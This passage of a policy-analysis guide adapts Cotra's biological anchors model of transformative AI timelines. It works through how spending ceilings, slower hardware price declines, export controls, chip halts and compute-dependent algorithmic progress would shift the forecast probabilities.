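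The chips also last much longer than a run. If they lose their value evenly over four years, as Epoch AI assumes, a 100-day run uses up about 7% of what they cost. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, an older forecast in Situational Awareness, predicted that single training clusters would cost more than $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A 100-day run on a $1 trillion cluster would cost roughly $70 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. This is below the 1% ceiling, although the whole cluster would cost about three times that limit.

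By the same arithmetic, a 100-day run that cost 1% of GDP would need chips worth about 15% of GDP, three times the budget of Cotra's whole megaproject. The chips could be worth somewhat less, because Cotra's prices are based on renting, which also covers electricity and the owner's profit. A ten-month run would need chips worth only about 5% of GDP, but tournament participants noted a general view that experiments lasting more than a few months are unwise. So current investment does not show that 1% is too low, and the cost of the chips supports Hadshar's view that 1% is an upper bound.

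The largest known run costs only about a sixtieth of a ceiling of 0.1% of GDP, so the ceiling would not restrict developers immediately. It would seem to if an analyst entered 3% of GDP as the cost of the largest run.

### Choosing between a lower ceiling and slower growth

Lowering the maximum share of GDP is a good way to model a policy that affects only the largest runs. For example, a law might limit spending on each run to a share of GDP, or competition rules might keep any company from becoming rich enough to pay for a megaproject. A government might also rule out a national AI project, which would leave the maximum at what a private company could afford. Cotra's estimate of $100 billion for 2040 is about 0.26% of that year's GDP.

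If the law caps spending at a fixed dollar amount, the analyst should also keep the ceiling from rising with GDP. Holding the limit at its 2035 level of $33 billion would remove another 0.2 OOM by 2050.

Slower growth is a better match for policies that delay each expansion, such as long waits for building permits or restrictions on borrowing. The two changes can give the same result in one year and very different results in others. A 0.1% ceiling allows a $51 billion run in 2050, and so does a spending path that doubles every 4.4 years instead of every two:

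| Year | OOM removed by a 0.1% ceiling | OOM removed by slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2035 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2040 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 2050 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2060 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2070 | 1.0 | 0 |

Slower spending growth and the lower ceiling both give a probability of 40% by 2050. Slower growth lowers the probability by 2035 from 16% to 12%, while the lower ceiling has no effect by then. Spending on the slower path catches up with the baseline in about 2068, but the lower ceiling keeps spending one order of magnitude below it. Combining the two changes gives the same result as slower growth alone until 2050, when spending on the slower path reaches 0.1% of GDP.

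## Slowing the fall in hardware prices

Developers with unchanged budgets can also lose compute if each dollar buys less of it. In Cotra's model, the price of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years until a dollar buys 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst can represent a policy that affects chips by lengthening the halving time or raising the price in every year.

### What FLOP per dollar includes

Manufacturers state a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. To turn this into FLOP per dollar, an analyst needs to know how much of that speed training achieves, how long the chip stays in use, and what it costs to buy and run. Rental prices make this easier, because they already cover the hardware and the electricity. The formula is then

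FLOP per dollar = peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600 / hourly rent

The V100, the chip Cotra started from, has a peak speed of about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If it runs at a third of that speed and costs $1 an hour, it performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, close to Cotra's figure of 10¹⁷.

For a chip that a company buys, the analyst multiplies the chip's speed by its working life in seconds and divides by its price. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* gives 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar for the TPU v6e, a Google AI chip. Bit-operations weight each operation by the length of the numbers involved, so one FLOP on 16-bit numbers counts as 16. The TPU therefore provides about 2.25 × 10¹¹ 16-bit FLOP per second per dollar. Over four years at a third of peak speed, it would provide 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. This is 24 times the template's figure for 2025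 and 2.5 times the figure Cotra adopted in 2022, but it leaves out electricity, buildings and networking.

### Cotra's reasons for 2.5 years and 10²⁴

Cotra's model assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the report, Cotra acknowledged that the price had recently been halving only every three to four years. She chose the faster rate because she had heard good things about some upcoming chips and expected a return to the long-term trend. Two years later, Alexander thought her prediction was looking good.

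The long-term trend was faster. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI forecasting, cites data compiled by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber on the number of instructions per second that a dollar buys. That number grew about tenfold every five years from 1940 to 2014, so the price halved roughly every 19 months.

Cotra also sketched where the next improvements might come from. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises the sketch as a 144-fold gain over about 20 years, from better chip designs and cheaper production. That gain would halve the price about every 2.8 years, whereas halving it every 2.5 years would require a 256-fold gain over the same period.

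Part of that gain doesn't depend on better chips. If designs stopped improving so quickly, manufacturers could spread their research costs over more years of sales, and competition would push prices down. Buyers could also keep a chip longer before it became obsolete. Cotra therefore expected compute to keep getting cheaper even if technical progress slowed.

The maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar allows about six more orders of magnitude of improvement by 2100. This is half as many as the industry achieved between the 1960s and the 2020s, so Cotra assumed that progress would slow considerably over the century.

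Cotra thought the hardware forecast was probably the least informed part of the model. The figures are especially weak after about 2040 because the 144-fold sketch covers only 20 years. After that, the forecast depends more on new technologies such as optical computing, which uses light to calculate. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, the prospect of such technologies was Cotra's main argument, and the right halving time depends on how likely they are to make compute cheaper.

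### Measured trends

Epoch AI's newest estimate is that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%), which is faster than Cotra assumed. At that rate, the price of a given amount of performance halves every 1.7 years, and even at the low end of the interval it halves every 2.3 years. Epoch measures performance in bit-operations per second and averages price-performance across the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter.

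New chips cost more than old ones, but their performance has risen much faster than their price. After adjusting for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its 2016 launch. It performs roughly 200 times as well, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

| Trend | What it measures | Growth a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's template | FLOP per dollar, based on rental prices | 32% | 2.5 years |
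| Epoch AI, newest estimate | Bit-operations per second per dollar, average of purchases | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Older Epoch AI trend, cited by Hadshar | Price-performance of leading GPUs | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 1940 to 2014 | Instructions per second per dollar | 56% | 1.6 years |

The choice of number format can change the trend. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts theoretical peak speed on 32-bit numbers, divided by the purchase price in 2024 dollars, and excludes running costs. Developers now usually train on numbers with fewer bits, which chips process faster, so the 32-bit series can understate how much computation they get. Counting bit-operations can also miss this gain, because a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may get twice as many FLOP from the same chip while the number of bit-operations stays the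 same.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes Cotra's price trend as pretty close to the real one. That is true over a few years, because the difference between 32% and 49% growth compounds to less than a factor of two in five years. By 2050, however, the faster trend would add 1.3 OOM and raise the simplified model's baseline probability from 48% to 58%. A policy that stopped hardware progress would then have a larger effect.

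### Three cases to 2050

To see how much hardware prices matter, an analyst can keep the template's starting price and spending path and change only the price halving time. The baseline uses 2.5 years, and the slower case uses 4.1 years, the median forecast from the tournament. In the most extreme case, a dollar never buys more compute than it did in 2025.

| | Halving every 2.5 years | Halving every 4.1 years | No improvement after 2025 |
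|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Affordable compute in 2050 (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10³² | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Compute lost by 2050 (OOM) | 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Probability by 2030 | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Probability by 2040 | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Probability by 2050 | 48% | 38% | 24% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 76% | 32% |
| Year in which it reaches 50% | 2051 | 2060 | not this century |

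The losses depend on how many times the price of hardware halves. In the baseline, it halves ten times in 25 years, which increases the compute a dollar buys by 3.0 orders of magnitude (OOM). With a halving time of 4.1 years, it halves 6.1 times, a gain of 1.8 OOM. The difference is 1.2 OOM, or about 0.05 OOM for each year of the slower trend. If prices don't fall at all, developers lose 0.12 OOM a year.

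The loss from a lower GDP ceiling, by contrast, stops growing in 2042:

| Year | OOM lost, halving every 4.1 years | OOM lost, no improvement | OOM lost, ceiling of 0.1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2040 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 2050 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2060 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 2070 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| 2100 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 1.0 |

Slower hardware progress removes relatively little compute by 2030, but by 2060 it removes more than the lower ceiling does. The loss would keep growing forever if hardware had no maximum. But the baseline reaches its maximum in 2078, and developers with a halving time of 4.1 years then start to catch up. By 2100 they are only 0.9 OOM behind and the probability is back up to 76%, so most of the effect doesn't show in the figures for that year.

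Alexander tried a halving time of 3.5 years in *Biological Anchors*. He also lowered the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP and economic growth to 2%, sped up algorithmic progress, and gave more weight to the lifetime and evolution hypotheses. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But some of them make the date later and others make it earlier, so the small total shift isn't evidence that hardware prices don't matter. In the simplified model, the 3.5-year halving time alone moves the 50% date from 2051 to 2057.

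### nostalgebraist's objection

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's Law would continue indefinitely. Moore's Law is strictly the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but here it means the continuing fall in the price of computation. If that fall never stops, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of compute, even enough to repeat evolution.

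nostalgebraist recalculated the forecast to show this, including a version with algorithmic progress but no Moore's Law. He warned against trusting even that version very far, because Cotra had spent little time on the algorithmic forecast. The simplified model also shows a strong dependence on hardware. If FLOP per dollar stays at its 2025 level while spending and algorithms follow their usual paths, the probability falls by half for 2050, to 24%, and by more than half for 2100, to 32%.

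nostalgebraist's description of hardware as mattering more than everything else fits the forecast for 2100 much better than the one for 2050. Freezing spending at $1 billion instead gives 26% by 2050, almost the same as freezing hardware, but by 2100 it gives 59%, compared with 32% for frozen hardware. Between 2025 and 2100, hardware adds 6.4 OOM to the baseline, while spending adds only about 3.4 because it reaches the GDP ceiling.

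Matthew Barnett made a similar objection on Twitter in 2022. He thought Cotra's model gives transformative AI a high probability this century because it assumes that fast progress in hardware and algorithms will continue for many decades, an assumption he considered questionable. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky answered that he had meant only to point out how many modelling approaches the report took. He hadn't meant to deny that someone could plausibly use the framework to reach a much later date, and he accepted that his wording had been unclear.

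Alexander gave two different responses to nostalgebraist's objection. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 review of a later forecasting model, he wrote that there was nothing wrong with a forecast that depended on one very important value, but that readers could see many parameters and not notice how much the result depended on one of them. He was less sympathetic in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, where he replied that continued hardware progress is one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is useful once people accept them. He also thought developers were on track to build human-level AI before Moore's Law broke down, so the question hadn't mattered much.

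This is a reasonable defence of the original forecast, but it doesn't help someone estimating the effect of a policy. A government can restrict the chip industry, whereas it can't do much about the chance of a meteor within a few years. The model's dependence on hardware prices therefore matters for policy, because it implies that a restriction on hardware could have a large effect if it lasted for decades, provided that Cotra's requirements distribution is roughly right.

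### Export controls

Export controls deny better chips to one group of buyers. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, projects that by 2027, training on older chips that comply with the controls could cost developers in China roughly ten times as much as training on the best ones. The projection assumes that the controls work perfectly and that the United States doesn't raise the performance threshold above which they apply.

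CNAS expects this gap of one OOM to grow over time, because other buyers keep getting better chips. If the threshold stays fixed, the analyst should hold the restricted buyer's FLOP per dollar at the level of the best permitted chip. At Epoch AI's measured rate of 49% a year, a buyer limited to one generation of chips falls tenfold behind in just under six years. At the template's slower rate, this takes more than eight years. If the government instead raised the threshold as chips improved, the gap would stay constant, and the analyst could lower FLOP per dollar by that amount.

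CNAS also estimates that restricted developers would be only two to three years behind the frontier. It puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at eight to nine months, and at that rate better algorithms make up for a tenfold penalty in 27 to 30 months. The template's total growth rate before 2042 gives a similar delay of 2.7 years, but the agreement is partly a coincidence because Cotra's rate combines growth in spending, hardware and algorithms. With her algorithmic progress alone, making up for the same penalty would take about ten years. The CNAS estimate also depends on new algorithms remaining widely available, and CNAS notes that some leading companies had begun to withhold information about their best models.

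The analyst should apply the penalty only to the restricted country's developers. Lowering FLOP per dollar by one order of magnitude for everyone would model a worldwide delay instead of a gap between two countries.

### Quotas and halts to chip development

Engineers can keep improving chips under a production quota, so an analyst who represents the resulting shortage as a higher price can leave the price halving time at 2.5 years, as long as the shortage doesn't get worse. If demand keeps growing while the quota stays fixed, the premium buyers pay because of the shortage will probably rise, and the analyst should increase it over time.

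A quota on the number of chips would let developers replace old chips with much faster ones. Replacing a thousand P100s with a thousand GB300s, for example, gives about 200 times the performance. To prevent this, the quota would have to limit the total computing power of the chips that factories produce.

A halt to chip development stops or slows the fall in hardware prices, but developers keep their existing chips and can buy more of the same design. Suppose the last new design goes on sale in 2030 and the price of compute then stays constant. By 2050, developers have 2.4 orders of magnitude less compute than if prices had kept falling, and the probability is 28% instead of 48%.

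The price would probably continue to fall somewhat, for the reasons Cotra gave. Manufacturers would no longer need to recover the cost of designing a new chip every year or two, and they would get better at making the old one. Developers could also learn to use more of each chip's peak speed. If these changes made compute five times cheaper by 2050, the probability would be 34%. An estimate that sets hardware progress to zero is therefore close to the largest effect a halt could have.

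The effect of a limit on hardware development also depends on how it defines development. A ban on smaller transistors alone would still allow gains from more specialised chips. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that AI developers gained a great deal from switching to GPUs, which perform many calculations in parallel, and that transistor counts don't reflect this gain. Further specialisation could bring more. Bitcoin miners already use chips built for a single calculation, which are orders of magnitude more efficient at it than general-purpose processors. AI training is harder to specialise for because it involves a wider and changing range of operations.

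A halt would still reduce compute after it ended. If engineers did no work on new chips from 2030 to 2040 and then resumed at the old pace, prices would stay ten years behind the baseline. Developers would have 1.2 OOM less compute in 2050, and the probability would be 38%. The analyst can model this by delaying the price path by ten years from 2040 onwards. The delay would be shorter if the halt banned only the sale of new chips, because companies could design them in secret or hold finished designs until the ban ended.

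Limits on spending may also slow hardware progress, although the model treats the two as independent. Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, and they may need to spend more and more to keep improving chips at the same rate. If AI developers stopped increasing their budgets, that research money could also stop growing. Combining a ceiling of 0.1% of GDP with a 4.1-year halving time gives a probability of 30% by 2050, compared with 40% for the ceiling alone. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because many improvements to AI chips come from a semiconductor industry that also serves other customers.

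### Buying chips closer to cost

Prices can also fall without technical progress, because sellers charge far more than the chips cost to make. In an online discussion of Cotra's model, one commenter noted that Nvidia charged $33,000 for an H100, although its piece of silicon was about as large as the one in the 4090, a gaming graphics card. The commenter guessed that Nvidia could break even at $1,500. A large government could pay close to that by pressuring Nvidia or getting its own industry to make a comparable chip. This would make chips 22 times cheaper, which the commenter described as gaining nine years overnight.

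The nine-year estimate seems to count only growth in spending, which doubles every two years. A factor of 22 is 1.3 OOM, and effective compute in the baseline grows by 0.37 OOM a year before 2042, so the gain is about 3.6 years. The factor is also too high. An H100 needs expensive memory and packaging that a gaming card doesn't have, and a data centre also needs networking, power and buildings. If chips make up 60% of the total cost, even free chips would make compute only 2.5 times cheaper, a gain of 0.4 OOM.

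The basic point is still right. Epoch AI reports that most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia's GPUs, which offer less performance per dollar than Google's TPU v6e because Nvidia's margins are relatively high. Google designs the TPU itself, so at least one developer can already avoid paying some of Nvidia's margin. But this saving is available only once. Once the margin is gone, compute gets cheaper only as fast as production costs fall.

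This means that the seller may absorb some of a restriction's effect by accepting less profit. If a government imposed a 100% tax on AI chips, Nvidia could lower its price to keep customers, and buyers would pay less than double. A state that exempted its own project from the tax and bought chips at close to cost could even get cheaper compute than any company had before. If that project also had the largest budget, the restricted run should use the project's price instead of the market price.

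## Deciding what happens to algorithmic progress under a restriction

Limits on spending and hardware reduce the compute developers can afford, but in Cotra's model they leave algorithmic progress unchanged, so developers regain lost effective compute even while their budgets and chips stay the same. How long the limits delay transformative AI therefore depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and on whether they would keep improving at that rate if researchers had less compute.

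### Where Cotra's halving times came from

Cotra forecast that the compute required would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, a fall of 0.09 to 0.15 OOM a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her as saying that she had spent less time on this forecast than on any other main component of the model.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six leading classifiers, released between 2012 and 2019, until each matched AlexNet's performance, and measured the computation required. The best 2019 classifier needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, and the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also used a second-hand summary of a 2013 survey of six fields, in which halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

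Cotra then lengthened these times, because large groups of researchers had worked directly on the narrow tasks in the studies, whereas nobody can measure progress on a transformative model before one exists. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

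By the estimate Alexander uses, algorithms have since improved about threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOM). The classifier study alone would have given 0.23 OOM a year, which Cotra adjusted down to about 0.10. So roughly a third of the error came from her adjustment and the rest from the study.

### The 2025 update and Alexander's review

In 2025, John Crox used Epoch AI's measurements to update Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's approach to include AI systems that speed up AI research. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander applies most of Crox's criticisms to Cotra as well. He concludes that her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but that she expected algorithms to improve by a factor of only 1.3 a year.

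Alexander's explanation is that measured progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on a task like AlexNet's, while frontier AI still had much more room to improve.

The review and the update give different figures:

| | Alexander's review | Crox's update |
|---|---|---|
| Actual growth in training compute, per year | 3.6 times | 4 to 5 times |
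| Actual algorithmic progress, per year | 3.0 times | about 3 times |
| Actual growth in effective compute, per year | 10.7 times | about 12 times |
| Growth in effective compute that the forecasts expected | 3.6 times | about 2.5 times |
| Davidson's original date | 2043 | about 2040 |
| Date after the update | 2030 | about 2030 |

They agree on algorithms. The 10.7 and the 12 differ because the update uses a higher growth rate for training compute.

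The expected growth is harder to reconcile. Alexander uses 3.6 both for the actual growth in training compute and for the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected. If the expected total was 3.6 and algorithms contributed 1.3, then spending and hardware must have contributed 2.8. In Cotra's template they contribute only 1.9 from 2025 onwards, which makes the total about 2.4. This is close to the update's figure for Davidson's model, and it is the better number to compare with 10.7 when using the template. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms then account for a little over half of the shortfall and compute for the rest.

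Alexander also attributes the new date of 2030 to Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone moved Davidson's model only to late 2034. The update also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Together, the changes gave late 2028 in the central case, so it would be misleading to cite 2030 as the result of correcting growth rates alone.

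### How the rate changes the delay

With Cotra's spending and hardware inputs, losing one OOM of affordable compute causes these delays at different rates of algorithmic progress:

| Algorithmic progress | OOM a year | Delay before 2042 | Delay after 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's average (halving every 3 years) | 0.10 | 2.7 years | 4.3 years |
| Image-classifier study (every 16 months) | 0.23 | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |
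| Threefold a year (every 7.6 months) | 0.48 | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Tenfold a year (every 3.6 months) | 1.00 | 0.8 years | 0.9 years |

Correcting Cotra's rate to threefold a year therefore cuts the later delay from 4.3 years to 1.6. Threefold is a common estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with halving times between six and eight months. The tenfold rate is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and is meant to include post-training, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Its 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year. Published estimates often rely on a few models whose training compute outsiders have to guess, and small changes in the statistical method can change the results a lot.

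The delays in the table assume that algorithms can keep improving. But if they improve threefold a year, they reach all of Cotra's maximum gains between 2029 and 2035. If an analyst shortens the halving time without changing the maximums, algorithmic progress stops well before 2042, and losing one OOM after that date causes a delay of 7.5 years. Assuming a shorter halving time then makes the estimated delay longer, when it should make it shorter.

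The maximum gains also affect the baseline. In the simplified model, threefold progress with Cotra's maximums moves the 50% date only from 2051 to 2047. Without any maximum, it moves to 2036, or to 2033 if the analyst also counts threefold progress between 2020 and 2025. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones, but this is true only if the correction also removes the maximums or raises them considerably.

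Removing the maximums on algorithmic progress altogether makes the compute requirement implausibly low. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they gain almost 12 orders of magnitude by 2050, and the median requirement under the lifetime hypothesis falls from 10²⁸ to about 10¹⁶ FLOP. By Carlsmith's estimate, a human brain performs that much computation in about 12 seconds. It would be more sensible to use a higher maximum than Cotra's and report when algorithms reach it.

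### A model in which research needs compute

These delay estimates all assume that a restriction doesn't slow algorithmic progress. But researchers test new methods by training models, so they can run fewer tests with less compute. Later forecasting models allow for this. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE model both treat compute for experiments as an input to AI research.

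*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes the connection as strong as possible. Its model has two equations, in which task length is the time a person would need for software tasks that AI systems complete half the time:

task length = F(A × C)

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is the gain from better algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. F converts effective compute into task length. The exponent λ determines how much faster research goes with more experimental compute, and β determines how much harder each further percentage gain becomes. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

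Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of both C and A, which in turn halves the growth of task length. An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, so a tenfold increase in experimental compute eventually yields a nearly tenfold algorithmic gain.

OpenAI's research compute, estimated from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025. Task length also grew roughly exponentially over almost the same period, doubling about every seven months, as the model predicts. Within each of two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the models use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in task length within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute.

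The comparison supports the link between training compute and task length. It can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments, because the algorithms within each family don't change. OpenAI's history can't show this either, because its compute grew while its algorithms improved, and the same data would fit a model in which algorithms improved independently of compute.

If the model is right, slower growth in compute could delay AI progress by years. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests.

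Adding human researchers changes the result little. Halving the growth of compute still lowers the growth of task length by about 45%, instead of 50%, even if companies keep hiring at the same pace. A much larger exception is a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without additional compute. The model explicitly excludes this case, so it applies only until such an acceleration begins.

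### Algorithms that need large training runs

Limits on compute can also reduce the gains from methods already discovered, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI's summary, a modern transformer is 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The gain exceeds 20,000 times when extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP.

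Most of that gain comes from the transformer and from a later change in the balance between model size and training data. Much of the yearly progress researchers measured may therefore have come from using these two innovations in larger and larger runs. A FLOP cap would end that source of progress immediately. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ extends the trend by five orders of magnitude.

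Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, held compute constant instead. They combined public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. This is slower than threefold a year but still much faster than Cotra assumed, and it doesn't depend on larger training runs. At that rate, losing one OOM after 2042 would cause a delay of about 2.5 years.

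How much a cap would slow measured progress depends on how companies measure it. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. If it tested the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, the gain might be 2.5 times. Davidson thinks this bias is small because companies probably compare algorithms only months apart, before training compute has grown much. An estimate that compares models many years apart would be more misleading.

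### Whether scarcity would change research

Peter Barnett listed 36 innovations in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each. Nine needed almost no compute because they were more efficient ways to do the same calculation. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the template's figure for the largest training run of 2025.

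A cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Counting innovations gives a small improvement the same weight as the transformer. The list also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at large scale and the private work of the leading companies. The compute used to develop an innovation has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median for innovations that need a significant amount of compute will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. A cap at that level could slow research more than the historical list suggests.

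But researchers would also adapt. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that suit small systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly raises the possibility that researchers have developed algorithms that work best in large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If a law stopped that growth, they would have a reason to work on other kinds of algorithms. Nobody has observed frontier research under such a law, so any estimate of the size of this effect is a guess.

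### Evidence from 2026

Recent measurements suggest that AI progress has sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses that record and reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

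An analyst shouldn't make the forecast's rate of algorithmic progress seven times faster, because larger training runs also lower the loss and the published series doesn't separate their effect from that of better algorithms or data. A forum post in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast decline in loss includes progress from those two years, and spreading the decline over them gives an average of roughly 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate.

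Loss also misses part of the progress. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models became far more capable through post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of capability don't show the same break in trend. The loss data are a good reason to test a faster rate of algorithmic progress, but they don't supply a new halving time.

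*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) bears more directly on whether research depends on compute. This benchmark tests how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, runs the experiments on one H100 for up to 40 hours. The benchmark has eight research tasks and compares each AI system with the best attempt by the 24 human experts recruited for them.

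The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the experts to reach the same score, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading systems, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled at a steady rate throughout, about every 14.6 months.

In the equation for algorithmic progress, choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding experimental compute. If the gains from better choices double every three months, they add 1.2 OOM a year, while affordable compute in the template adds 0.27. Halving the growth of compute would then slow algorithmic progress by about 9%, instead of the 50% expected if experiment choice did not improve. At the older rate of one doubling every 14 months, it would slow progress by about 26%.

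Those figures probably understate the importance of compute. The TasteVal tasks are easy to check and give quick feedback, and frontier research often involves experiments far larger than one chip can run. The benchmark also measures how much sooner a system finishes on the same hardware, and a system that finishes twice as fast may not be able to do the same work with half the chips. Jaffe and Sherburn show that if the trend carried over, the probability in the AI Futures Model that better research judgement alone causes runaway progress would rise from 51% to 88%.

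Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that additional AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of research inside AI companies without compute becoming a bottleneck. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the claim that research can't speed up without more compute, but that a bottleneck could plausibly appear later. The assumption that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute therefore looks too strong as a central case, though it is still useful as one end of a range.

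### Entering both assumptions in the spreadsheet

To treat algorithmic progress as independent of compute, an analyst uses the same halving times and maximum gains in the baseline and restricted runs. To make it depend on compute, the analyst has to calculate the gain year by year. A column for each hypothesis can hold the total gain in OOM:

gain(t) = gain(t − 1) + r × (1 − s + s × c(t)/c₀)

Here r is the measured rate of algorithmic progress, c(t) is the growth in affordable compute in year t, and c₀ is the growth in compute over the period in which researchers measured r. All three are in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. The share of progress that depends on growth in compute is s, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). With Alexander's figures, r is 0.48 and c₀ is 0.56.

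The gain starts at zero in 2025 and stops at the hypothesis's maximum. Effective compute is affordable compute multiplied by 10^gain(t).

The baseline run needs the same formula. Growth in affordable compute slows in 2042 even without a policy, so algorithmic progress that depends on it must slow as well. If the analyst applies the formula only to the restricted run, part of that slowdown will look like an effect of the policy.

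Suppose that all growth in compute stops worldwide in 2030. The simplified model gives these probabilities by 2050:

| Algorithmic progress | Unrestricted | Compute frozen from 2030 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rate and maximum gains, independent | 48% | 15% | 33 |
| Threefold a year, Cotra's maximum gains, independent | 53% | 17% | 36 |
| Threefold a year, no maximum, independent | 88% | 78% | 10 |
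| Half dependent on compute (s = 0.5), no maximum | 81% | 46% | 35 |
| Fully dependent on compute (s = 1), no maximum | 65% | 10% | 55 |

The same freeze lowers the probability by 10 to 55 percentage points. Assuming full dependence gives the largest effect because the freeze also stops algorithmic progress. That assumption is slightly too extreme, since researchers would still have their existing compute. In the equation from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, holding experimental compute constant slows progress gradually. If λ is 1, algorithms gain about one more OOM in the 20 years after the freeze, and the probability by 2050 is about 15% instead of 10%.

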